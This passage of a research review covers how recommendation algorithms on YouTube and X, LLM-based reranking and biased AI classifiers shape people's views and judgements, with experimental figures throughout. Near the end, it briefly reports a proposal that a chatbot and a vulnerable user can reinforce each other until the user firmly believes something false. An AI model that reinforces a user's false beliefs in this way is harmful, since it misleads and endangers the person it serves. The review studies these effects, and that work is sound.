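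For someone who made all four choices, the slanted lists therefore changed between a quarter and a half of one video, on average. This is a mild filter bubble and is unlikely to change many minds, although Liu and colleagues describe their manipulation as "heavy-handed".

In most comparisons, the recommendations had no detectable effect on policy views, and the researchers found no consistent effect on trust in the media or hostility between parties. They averaged each person's survey answers into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Each of the first three experiments had an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. One step on a five-point question is worth 0.25, so a shift of 0.04 equals 16% of people moving one step on every question.

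There were two exceptions, both in the third experiment, which had the largest sample after exclusions. With slanted lists, conservatives ended up 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 more conservative. Both effects remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The abstract's phrase "no detectable polarizing effects" is therefore slightly too strong, and the title's "limited" is more accurate.

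The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea by showing participants a fixed series of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The increase had no detectable effect on their views. But moderates shifted modestly toward the side their series supported, so the videos could persuade people. Liu and colleagues also found that the videos YouTube actually recommended after extreme ones were slightly more moderate.

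Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, which Liu and colleagues point out is long for such research. In comparable experiments published in the same journal over a decade, the median exposure was 101 seconds, and some of them changed people's views. But Tufekci described a process that takes much longer than one sitting. Effects too small to detect after 23 minutes might add up over a year. The researchers also surveyed people only immediately afterwards, so the two shifts they detected might have faded by the next day. Experiments on live feeds, such as those on X and the studies that Meta joined during the 2020 US election, can run for longer.

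The choice of topics also limits the result. Most adults have already heard arguments about guns and wages. For ethical reasons, Liu and colleagues avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism, which are prominent in accounts of radicalisation.

### A year of viewing and two surveys

Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, ran an observational study over a longer period. They surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later, asking whether they would support groups that broke the law or used violence for causes they believed in. They then compared the YouTube histories of 52 people who had become much more extreme with those of 286 whose answers had changed little.

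Over the year, the videos watched by the more extreme group contained 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance. But the group's exposure to both declined during the year, whereas a rabbit hole would have increased it. The data also don't show which videos were recommended, so it is possible that people who were already becoming angrier looked for angrier videos.

The study does suggest a feedback loop between viewers and the people who make the videos. A rise in angry uploads on channels that the more extreme group watched heavily predicted a rise in that group's angry viewing about three days later, and a rise in angry viewing also predicted a rise in angry uploads. But news events, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, could have made both uploads and viewing angrier, and Chandio and Nithyanand say that their method does not establish cause. Liu and colleagues kept the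 supply of videos fixed, so their experiments could not detect this kind of loop.

### Nudging the algorithm or the user

Yu and colleagues intervened in the loop between viewing and recommendations on YouTube itself. They asked frequent users to install a browser extension for four weeks and analysed data from 1,188 of them. The first week was a baseline. For the next two weeks, one group's extension played news videos in a hidden tab every ten minutes, so that YouTube would treat them as news viewers. The videos came from two centrist outlets for every left-leaning and right-leaning one. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, with a button leading to YouTube's news section. A control group saw no change.

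The banner had no detectable effect on viewing, and only 12.7% of the people who saw it clicked the button. Changing the viewing history had a large effect:

| Group with hidden news videos | Week 1 | Weeks 2–3 | Week 4, after the nudge ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| News as a share of recommendations | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| News as a share of videos watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

This is good evidence that people watch more of what YouTube shows them, at least for news. Recommendations and viewing also became more politically balanced, although conservatives still chose videos well to the right of their recommendations. Watching more news had no detectable effect on political participation, the accuracy of people's beliefs or hostility between parties. The exposure was short, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

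The researchers also used the daily records to estimate how strongly recommendations and viewing affect each other. A one-point rise in the share of news among recommendations led to a 0.16-point rise in the share of news watched the next day, while a one-point rise in the share of news watched raised the share recommended by only 0.02 points. They conclude that recommendations influence users more than the reverse, and that the loop amplified the effect of the nudge.

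The estimates imply that a 10-percentage-point increase in news's share of recommendations would raise its share of viewing by 1.6 points the next day, which would raise its share of recommendations by about 0.03 points the day after. This loop produces very little amplification, even if both shares tend to persist from day to day.

The 0.02 figure probably understates how much viewing affects recommendations, because it measures only one day's effect. The nudge added videos to people's histories, and after two weeks the share of news in their recommendations had doubled. The added videos were presumably still in their histories in the fourth week, which could explain why the share stayed high even if what people chose to watch had no effect.

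### Reordering the suggestions with a language model

A platform could also change recommendations by reordering them. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, using three language models and the sidebar suggestions that bots had collected for the counterfactual study. In each of 9,848 cases, a model received summaries of ten videos a person had watched and 30 that YouTube suggested next, then reordered the suggestions.

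One prompt asked only for the order that best fitted the person's history. A second prompt also asked the model to include a wider range of topics and views, and to move conspiratorial or extreme videos down. The researchers scored each order by the probability that a problematic video ranked above one that was not. A score of 0.5 means that problematic videos got no advantage, and lower scores mean that they tended to rank lower. For people with right-leaning histories, YouTube's own order scored 0.48, and the models scored as follows:

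| Model | Fit to history only | With added constraints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

When asked only to match the person's history, two of the three language models moved problematic videos up the ranking. All three also favoured videos that shared the person's political leaning, scoring 0.59 to 0.71, compared with 0.50 for YouTube's order. A simpler method that ranked videos by the similarity of their text had a similar effect, scoring 0.68 for problematic videos. The problem seems to come from matching suggestions closely to past viewing, with or without a language model.

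With the added constraints, all three models ranked problematic videos lower than YouTube's own order did. The constraints also removed most of the models' advantage in relevance, which the researchers measured by how highly each order placed the suggestion most similar to the video the person watched next. The constrained orders still did at least as well as YouTube's on this measure. The range of political views near the top of their lists was not detectably wider than in YouTube's order.

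GPT-4o-mini classified videos as problematic or not, and human reviewers agreed with it on only 62% of the videos it flagged. The reviewers also often disagreed with each other. So some of the videos the constrained models moved down were probably harmless.

The test cannot show how viewers would respond to the reordered lists, because nobody watched anything from them. Some viewers might search for the videos that a new ranking moved down. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, conservatives kept choosing videos more partisan than the ones recommended to them.

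## Switching X's feed algorithm on and off

Researchers tested the real feed on X, formerly Twitter, for seven weeks, compared with the roughly 23 minutes people spent on the imitation of YouTube. In 2023 X offered its users two feeds. The default, "For you", used an algorithm to reorder posts, hide some and add others from accounts the user did not follow. "Following" showed only posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. Anyone could switch between them, so researchers could run an experiment without the company's help by paying people to use one or the other.

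In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 4,965 active American users recruited through the polling company YouGov. It ran from July to September 2023, after Elon Musk bought the platform but about a year before he endorsed Donald Trump. At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it until a final survey, seven weeks later on average. About 85% reported doing so always or most of the time.

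The design contains two experiments. The first measures the effect of switching the algorithm on, by comparing 580 people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one with 626 who stayed on the chronological feed. The second measures the effect of switching it off, by comparing 1,841 people who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one with 1,918 who stayed on the algorithmic feed.

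### Effects in one direction only

Switching the algorithm on moved several political opinions to the right. Switching it off did not move them back.

| Measured in the final survey | Stayed chronological | Algorithm switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues as a share of policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
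| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

The estimates for switching the algorithm on are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, a range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.7 to 8.7 percentage points for policy priorities, from 0.8 to 10.2 for the Trump investigations and from 1.8 to 13.0 for Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Gauthier and colleagues therefore also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). That would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. Engagement with X rose by 0.14 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.25).

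The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other). The estimated effect on the two combined was −0.004 standard deviations for switching the algorithm on and 0.002 for switching it off. The reported P value for switching on implies a margin of error of roughly ±0.04 standard deviations, so a very small effect remains possible.

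One estimate can be significant and the other not even when the underlying effects are the same size, so the two need to be compared directly. If switching the algorithm off simply undid the effect of switching it on, the estimates would sum to about zero. On the combined index, they are 0.124 for switching on and 0.017 for switching off, both in the conservative direction. Their sum is 0.14, with an interval of about 0.05 to 0.24. Because the interval excludes zero, the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance.

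One possible reason is that the algorithm had already shifted its long-term users' answers before the experiment began. That would explain why, on the three political questions in the table, people who had just switched to the algorithm ended up close to those who had been using it all along. However, people had chosen their own starting feeds, so the two halves of the table may differ for other reasons.

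All the political measures are self-reported. Participants knew which feed they were using, but not what the researchers expected to find. They were asked about policy and current events only in the final survey. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison of group averages, but nobody can tell which individuals changed their minds or whether the change lasted after September.

### How a list of followed accounts stores recommendations

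Gauthier and colleagues begin their explanation of the asymmetry with what the algorithm shows people. A browser extension saved the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen in each feed, and a language model classified them. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. The share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The share from news organisations fell the most, from 26.7% to 11.3%.

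Some of those posts come from accounts that the user doesn't yet follow but can choose to. Suppose someone follows 90 accounts, nine of them conservative. If all accounts post equally often, a tenth of the posts in the chronological feed are conservative. The person then tries the algorithmic feed and follows ten conservative activists who appear in it. After the person switches back to the chronological feed, 19 of the 100 accounts they follow are conservative, and so are 19% of the posts. More than half of those conservative posts come from accounts the algorithm introduced, even though it is now off.

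If an experimenter recruits this person only after the ten new follows, switching the algorithm off removes the strangers from the feed but leaves the activists. If the activists had changed the person's opinions, they would continue to reinforce that change, and the experiment would find no effect even though the algorithm had one.

A person's list of followed accounts therefore reflects both their taste and the system's earlier choices about what to show them, like the click log in the A and B example. A follow is more deliberate than a click, though, and it keeps adding posts to the feed until the person unfollows the account.

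To check this explanation, the researchers examined which accounts 2,387 participants followed at the end of the experiment. Only 556 of them had started on the chronological feed. In this group, switching the algorithm on increased how much people followed conservative accounts by 0.17 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.31) and conservative activists by 0.18 (0.05 to 0.32), with no detectable change for liberal accounts or news outlets. Conservative accounts seem to have made up 11.7% of the accounts followed by people switched to the algorithm, compared with 8.0% for those who stayed on the chronological feed. The article describes these percentages as the chance of following any conservative account, but the reported margin of error is too narrow for a yes-or-no outcome in groups this small. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

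The extension also recorded what people would have seen in chronological order, whichever feed they were using. After seven weeks, the share of posts by conservative accounts in these chronological feeds was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had not. The algorithm does not rank these feeds, so the difference probably comes from the new accounts people followed. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment. But only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and if about a quarter of them had begun on the chronological feed, the result depends on roughly 150 people.

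Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again, so the persistence of its effect is inferred from two different groups of people. The data also don't show that the new follows caused the change in opinions, since posts from strangers could have caused it on their own. A longer experiment could settle both points by switching the algorithm off again for everyone and removing the newly followed accounts for a random half.

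The two groups may also respond differently to a change of feed. Choosing the chronological feed took some effort, and the people who had done it were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the samples to match on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still influence both which feed a person chooses and how they react to a new one.

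### A shift to the right without a narrower feed

The results show opinion moving in one direction, which is different from a filter bubble. For Democrats, the algorithm raised conservative posts from 5.4% to 9.3% of political content, so their feeds became more mixed. By the entropy measure that Holtz and colleagues applied to podcasts, with liberal and conservative as the only categories, the variety of political posts in Democrats' feeds rose from 0.21 to 0.31. For Republicans and independents, the conservative share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%, which barely changed the entropy. The exception was activists' posts, where the algorithm favoured each user's own side.

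Opinions shifted in one direction, mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved. The sample was too small to test such differences reliably, but if the pattern is real, the algorithm widened policy disagreement between the parties' supporters without making them like each other less.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argued that the feed leaned right because the system promotes whatever people engage with, which happened to be more conservative at the time. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, which fits that account. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well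 before Musk bought the company. However, they think the effects depend partly on the preferences of a platform's owner, and their data cannot separate the two explanations.

The 2023 results do not show what the transformer in X's 2026 code promotes, and the current feed may have different effects. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that X's algorithm is opaque and constantly changing, so the same experiment could give a different result today.

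### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Before the X study, the main evidence on whether feed algorithms affect political attitudes came from experiments that removed the algorithm. During the 2020 US election, the political scientist Andrew Guess and 16 other academics worked on such experiments with researchers at Meta. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) describes the largest, which included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. Some received a chronological feed for three months, while the rest kept the default algorithm.

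The change to chronological order greatly reduced the time people spent on both platforms. On Facebook, it also raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds and cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half, according to Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Yet the researchers found no significant change in affective polarisation, polarisation over issues or political knowledge.

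Two related experiments on Facebook kept the algorithm but changed what it could show. One removed all reshared posts, which left users knowing less about the news but did not change their political attitudes. The other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. This reduction had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including candidate evaluations and belief in false claims.

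These experiments are good tests of whether current ranking was sustaining polarisation, so that removing it would noticeably reduce polarisation within three months. They are poor tests of whether ranking had contributed to polarisation in earlier years, because participants kept the friends, Pages and Groups they had accumulated while using a ranked feed. When the results came out, the project's leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. Their possible explanations included that three months was too short and that people had already been using the platforms for a long time (UT Austin News, *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, 2023).

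Gauthier and colleagues think that followed accounts help explain the Meta result. This is plausible because they also found no effect when they switched X's algorithm off. The explanation would probably apply more to Pages and Groups than to friends, since political agreement influences which Pages and Groups people join much more than whom they befriend, according to Iyer's summary of a companion study.

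But the X study offers little support for this explanation for affective polarisation, one of the main outcomes in the Meta experiments. Even switching X's algorithm on did not change affective polarisation. If the same were true of Facebook, there would have been no earlier effect for the followed accounts to preserve.

Differences between the platforms provide another explanation. Politics made up a small fraction of what people saw on Facebook, whereas about half the posts in the X feeds were political. Switching to chronological order increased political content on Facebook but reduced it on X. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) also point out, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, that Facebook introduced temporary emergency measures after the election to counter false claims of voter fraud. The comparison group was therefore using an unusual version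 of the algorithm for part of the study.

Participants' friends also complicate the comparison. Most of them still had ranked feeds, which influenced what they saw and shared, so participants with chronological feeds continued to see some posts the algorithm had selected for their friends.

Other changes to ranking have affected hostility between parties, even among people with long-established friends and follows. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American desktop users for up to six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

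On average, the alternatives lowered affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This is a small change, but Stray and colleagues compare it with an average rise of 0.6 points a year over recent decades. People's existing follows evidently do not stop a new ranking from affecting them. Chronological order may do little to reduce hostility because it does not select for friendlier posts. The 0.027 effect is also smaller than the 0.04 margin of error in the X study, which could easily have missed it.

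### Changes in what people post

These experiments all compare people who receive different selections from the same stock of posts. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, November 2026) argues that they overlook an effect on the stock itself. Ranking by engagement gives some messages a much larger audience than others. People who post learn which kinds spread and write more of them, which gradually changes the supply for everyone, including users with chronological feeds. On the blog Never Met a Science, the political scientist Kevin Munger had earlier made a similar argument about the Meta experiments, calling audience feedback to content producers "by far the largest effect".

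Randomly assigning individual users to feeds cannot detect how ranking changes what authors post. Suppose ranking has led authors to make one post in ten angrier. Those posts reach both the algorithmic and the chronological group, so the change largely cancels out when researchers compare the two groups. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomised trials suit outcomes for separate individuals but not collective ones, such as the polarisation of a society.

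The evidence is strongest for the first step in Clementson's argument, that ranking favours certain messages. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, researchers asked Twitter users how individual posts made them feel about each political side. Posts chosen by the engagement-based algorithm made them feel better about their own side and worse about the other than posts from a chronological feed did. Someone who wants to reach more people would therefore have a reason to write divisive posts.

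It is less certain whether authors respond to that incentive. Chandio and Nithyanand's YouTube data and Schnidman's model of the music industry both suggest they do, but neither study changed the ranking and then observed what people produced.

In the X experiment, 27% of participants posted at least once a day. But the experiment changed only the feeds they read, not the ranking of their own posts in other people's feeds, so it barely changed the rewards for posting. The same is true of the 2024 experiment. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform adopting one of their rankings would reduce polarisation more than their extension did, partly because creators would adapt, but they did not test this.

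A direct test would need to randomise authors instead of readers. A platform could rank some authors' posts by engagement and show other authors' posts chronologically, then compare what the two groups wrote over the following months. Authors also copy one another, so it would be better to randomise whole communities with few links between them. Without such a test, Clementson's argument is compatible with almost any result from the existing experiments, because even if a reader's attitudes stay the same when the feed changes, the supply of posts may still have changed.

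## An experiment in which a biased AI made people's judgements more biased

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, trained an AI on people's slightly biased answers and found that its output was more biased than the people had been. They then showed that output to new participants, whose answers became more biased. Most of the questions had known correct answers, so the researchers could tell whether people became more mistaken. The studies of Spotify, YouTube and X could show only that people changed, because musical tastes and political opinions have no correct answer. The main and supplementary experiments had 1,401 participants.

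### Twelve faces in half a second

In the first experiment, 50 online participants each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group. They said whether the faces in each group were, on average, more sad or more happy. The faces came from a set of 50 that blended sad and happy expressions in different proportions, so every group had a correct answer. Exactly half of the groups were more sad.

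Glickman and Sharot define bias as the share of "sad" answers minus 50%. Participants answered "sad" 53% of the time, a bias of 3 percentage points. Most of this bias came from the first quarter of the session, when they answered "sad" 56.7% of the time. The share fell to 51.9% over the rest of the session, so participants were largely correcting the bias by themselves.

The researchers then used all 5,000 answers as labels to train a convolutional neural network, a type of model common in image recognition. They tested it on 300 new groups, half of them sad, and it classified 65% as sad. This is an example of bias amplification, in which a model's output has a larger systematic error than its training labels.

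### How noise in the labels enlarged the bias

To find the cause, Glickman and Sharot trained the same network on three other sets of labels. The table shows bias toward "sad" in percentage points.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Bias in labels | Network's correct answers | Network's match with its type of label | Network's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 96% | 96% | 1 |
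| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 94% | 92% | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 69% | 15 |
| Random answers, 53% of them "sad" | 50% | 3 | 50% | 53% | 50 |

Three of the four sets have the same 3-point bias but differ in how much their labels depend on the faces. The network's bias is larger when the labels depend less on the faces.

The random labels are the simplest case. They have nothing to do with the faces, so the network can learn only that "sad" is slightly more common. If it predicts "sad" a fraction *q* of the time, the share of labels it matches is

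0.53*q* + 0.47(1 − *q*) = 0.47 + 0.06*q*.

A model that predicts "sad" 53% of the time, as often as it appears in the labels, matches 50.2% of them. Always predicting "sad" matches 53%, the highest score possible. Because training favours predictions that match the labels, it turns a 3-point bias towards "sad" into a 50-point bias.

People's answers do depend on the faces, but loosely. An invented example shows how an intermediate case can arise:

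| Type of group | Share of all groups | People who answer "sad" | Best single prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly sad | 35% | 70% | Sad |
| Nearly even | 30% | 60% | Sad |
| Clearly happy | 35% | 30% | Happy |

People in this example answer "sad" 53% of the time overall. A model that always predicts the likelier answer labels the first two types "sad", and these make up 65% of groups. It matches 67% of people's answers, whereas a model that reproduced their mix of answers at random would match only 56%. The bias grows because people call nearly even groups "sad" 60% of the time, while the model does so every time.

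Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, analysed the general case for data that follow bell curves. If three quarters of the labels are of one type and the features barely separate the two types, with averages half a standard deviation apart, the most accurate possible classifier predicts the majority label about 99% of the time. They call this kind of amplification unavoidable because any correction makes the predictions less accurate.

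That holds when the labels are correct. In the face experiment the labels are people's opinions, and a correction could reduce the match with those opinions without producing more wrong answers. Suppose half of the nearly even groups in the example are really sad and the model can't distinguish them from the rest. It will get half of them right whether it classifies them all as sad or splits its predictions equally, so splitting them would remove the bias without reducing true accuracy.

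Such a model would be right about 85% of groups, but the real network was right about only 66%, so it must also have learned imperfectly from noisy data. Leino and colleagues identify a second, avoidable source of amplification: standard training gives too much weight to weak clues when data are scarce. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found that, beyond a certain size, larger training sets reduced amplification in an image classifier. Training on more than 5,000 labels might therefore have removed some of the 15 points.

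### New participants learn the bias

Fifty new participants first judged 150 groups of faces on their own and answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more groups, and on each trial they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer on 33% of the trials where the network's answer differed from theirs and on almost none where it matched.

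The main measure was the answer people gave before they saw the network's. This rules out anchoring, in which a suggestion seen first pulls the later judgement towards it, at least for the face being judged. The share of "sad" first answers still rose to 56.3% on average. It was 50.7% in the first block of 50 trials and 61.4% in the sixth, approaching the network's 65%.

These participants had no overall bias at baseline, so the network gave them a bias instead of amplifying an existing one. The network was right 66% of the time, slightly more often than the first group of people, who were right 63% of the time. Trusting it was not foolish, and Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that learning from a system one believes to be superior can be perfectly rational. They report how biased the participants became, but not whether the participants made more mistakes overall.

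### Human partners and false descriptions

For comparison, the researchers replaced the network with people. Fifty participants saw 100 answers from the first group and then judged ten new groups of faces on their own. They answered "sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not detectably different from the first group's 53%. The network had learned from far more examples than the participants had, but a supplementary experiment found the same contrast when people and the network learned from identical data.

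Further groups of 50 then saw either the network's answers or these people's answers, and the researchers told some of them the wrong source.

| Real source of the answers | Source participants were told | Rise in "sad" answers from baseline | Answers changed after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| AI | Human | 3.9 points | 17% |
| Human | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
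| Human | Human | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

How the partner was described strongly affected whether people changed their answers immediately. When they thought the partner was an AI, they changed about a third of disputed answers, whether or not an AI had produced the partner's answers. The bias they learned depended more on the partner's answers than on the description, which had no significant effect on average bias but did affect how quickly the bias grew.

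Attitudes to AI may matter too. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, 295 people tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones, with guidance that was right only half the time. Among those who believed the guidance came from an AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart.

Glickman and Sharot conclude that AI amplifies human bias more than other people do. In *AI-induced hyper-learning in humans* (2024), they attribute such effects partly to the consistency of AI output, which makes any pattern in it easier to learn. But in this experiment, the network's answers had a bias of 15 points and the human partners' only 5, so a person who answered "sad" 65% of the time might have had as much influence as the network. Testing that would require human partners whose answers matched the network's in both bias and consistency.

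### Moving dots and financial managers

The second experiment used simple programmed algorithms, which let the researchers control the errors exactly. People watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage moved to the right. Then, before seeing an algorithm's estimate, they decided how much weight to give it. One algorithm was always correct. Another overestimated by 25 percentage points on average, and a third made random errors of about the same size in both directions.

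The 120 participants did 30 trials with each algorithm. Their own estimates were 0.6 points too high at baseline and 2.7 points too high with the biased algorithm, so they adopted about 2 points of its 25-point bias. In a follow-up, 50 people used only the biased algorithm for five blocks. Their bias averaged 5 points and grew by about a point per block.

The accurate algorithm improved people's judgement. Their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5, and by 3.6 points in a longer follow-up. Because this algorithm was never wrong, the result shows that people can learn from correct answers, but not how much they would gain from a realistic AI. The biased algorithm did not make people less accurate overall. Their average error with it was 14.7 points, but their mistakes were more often in one direction.

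Participants said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one. According to Glickman and Sharot, the two algorithms actually influenced them equally, and participants were unaware of how strongly the biased one had affected them. Equal influence is hard to establish, because it requires comparing a gain in accuracy with a gain in bias. One of their two methods also divides the change in bias by the baseline bias, which was close to zero on average, so small differences at baseline could greatly change the result.

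In a test with a real product, they prompted Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, for photographs of a financial manager. White men made up 85% of the results, though men of all races make up only 44% of financial managers in the United States. Participants saw six faces at a time, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. Between two rounds of this task, 50 people viewed the generated portraits, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and 50 others viewed abstract patterns.

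The first group chose the White man 32.4% of the time before the portraits and 38.2% afterwards. The control group's figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between these changes is 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 13). A supplementary experiment with a slightly different task gave similar results. No group saw human-made photographs with the same proportion of White men, so the effect may come from any one-sided set of pictures.

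### Whether the bias lasts and whether warnings help

Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effects last. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested people's judgements minutes after they stopped using a biased AI. Participants played doctors and classified invented tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 samples but was always wrong about one type, such as samples with 60% dark cells. The researchers then switched it off and showed participants 25 more samples.

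Their third experiment had 243 participants, including a group that never received any advice. The error rates on the misleading type were as follows:

| Group | First phase | Second phase, with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI advice, with a warning that AI can be biased | 32% | 15% |
| No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

People could do this task almost perfectly on their own, but those who had received the AI's advice without a warning still repeated its mistake after the AI was turned off. Vicente and colleagues (2025) had found the same kind of carry-over in an earlier comparison with an unassisted group.

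The evidence that warnings help is weaker. In the second phase, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, which is the comparison that directly tests the warning. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the carry-over because only the unwarned group differed significantly from the unassisted group. Their second experiment supports this conclusion better, because a similar warning significantly reduced errors over the whole session. After the AI was turned off, the error rates were about 14% with the warning and 28% without.

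A warning may work only when people can check the advice. The Transmitter describes an experiment, published in March 2026, in which people wrote essays on issues such as the death penalty using biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes moved toward the suggestions, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards made a difference. Unlike a judgement about the cells in a sample, an opinion about the death penalty can't be checked by looking again.

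Results from invented tissue samples may not apply in clinics. Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology Data Science Institute, commenting on Vicente and Matute's earlier work, told Scientific American that "the premise is not consistent with medical imaging". Researchers need to separately study trained professionals who check a model's suggestions.

Biased advice can also reverse a bias that people already have. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people chose character traits to fit photographs of strangers. People already tended to pick stereotypically male traits for men and female traits for women. Advice that followed the stereotypes strengthened this tendency. Advice that contradicted them reversed it, but had less influence on people's choices.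 The second experiment repeated the main comparison with about twice as many people per group. Because the advice was on screen when people chose, these results show that they followed it but not that they learned from it.

### A loop that nobody closed

Glickman and Sharot trained their network once, on the first group's 5,000 answers. They describe no retraining on answers from people who had learned its bias. The rise from 50.7% to 61.4% came from repeated exposure to one unchanging network. The dot algorithms followed fixed rules, and Stable Diffusion also stayed the same throughout. The experiments therefore tested the effect of people on a model and of a model on other people, but not the effect of those people back on the model, which would complete a feedback loop.

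Retraining might not have increased the bias further. In the invented example with three types of group, suppose the network's influence raised people's "sad" answers by 8 points for every type, to 78%, 68% and 38%. People would then answer "sad" 61% of the time overall, as the real participants did in the last block. But the more likely answer for each type would stay the same, so a new model would still predict "sad" for 65% of groups. If groups varied more gradually from sad to happy, the share of "sad" answers would rise above 50% for some slightly happy groups, and the model's bias would grow. Whether the bias levels off or keeps growing over many rounds therefore depends on details such as how the groups vary.

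The experiments show a small bias becoming a larger one in a single pass from people to a network to other people. The paper's abstract nonetheless describes "a snowball effect where small errors in judgement escalate into much larger ones", and later authors have repeated the claim. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites the experiments as documenting a snowball effect, then discusses the slow drift of whole cultures.

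In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés with recommendations from a biased AI. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) summarises the results, reporting that people who worked with a moderately biased system mirrored its racial preferences almost exactly. It adds that this "closes a vicious loop", because the decisions become part of the data for the next model. That is plausible, but the experiment measured only people's decisions, not their effect on later models.

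A loop can also form without retraining if a system responds to what a person has just said. Dohnány and colleagues propose that a chatbot and a vulnerable user can reinforce each other's statements over a long conversation, until the user firmly believes something false. Glickman and Sharot's network could not form such a loop, because the participants' answers did not affect its output.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarce. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of language models with those of human forecasters across categories of question. The correlation between them fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT appeared to −0.28 afterwards, whereas it should have risen if the models were passing on their errors. The high earlier figure suggests that the models had learned biases people already had. The later fall does not prove that the models had no influence, because the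 forecasters were answering different questions by then, which could itself have changed the pattern of errors.

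## Annotators who see a model's suggestions first

In the faces experiment, people learned a network's bias, but their answers never trained another model. Commercial and academic data labelling often includes that step. Many teams now show people a model's suggestion for each item and ask them to accept or correct it. The resulting labels become training data or the ground truth, which researchers treat as correct when they test a model.

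### From labelling to reviewing

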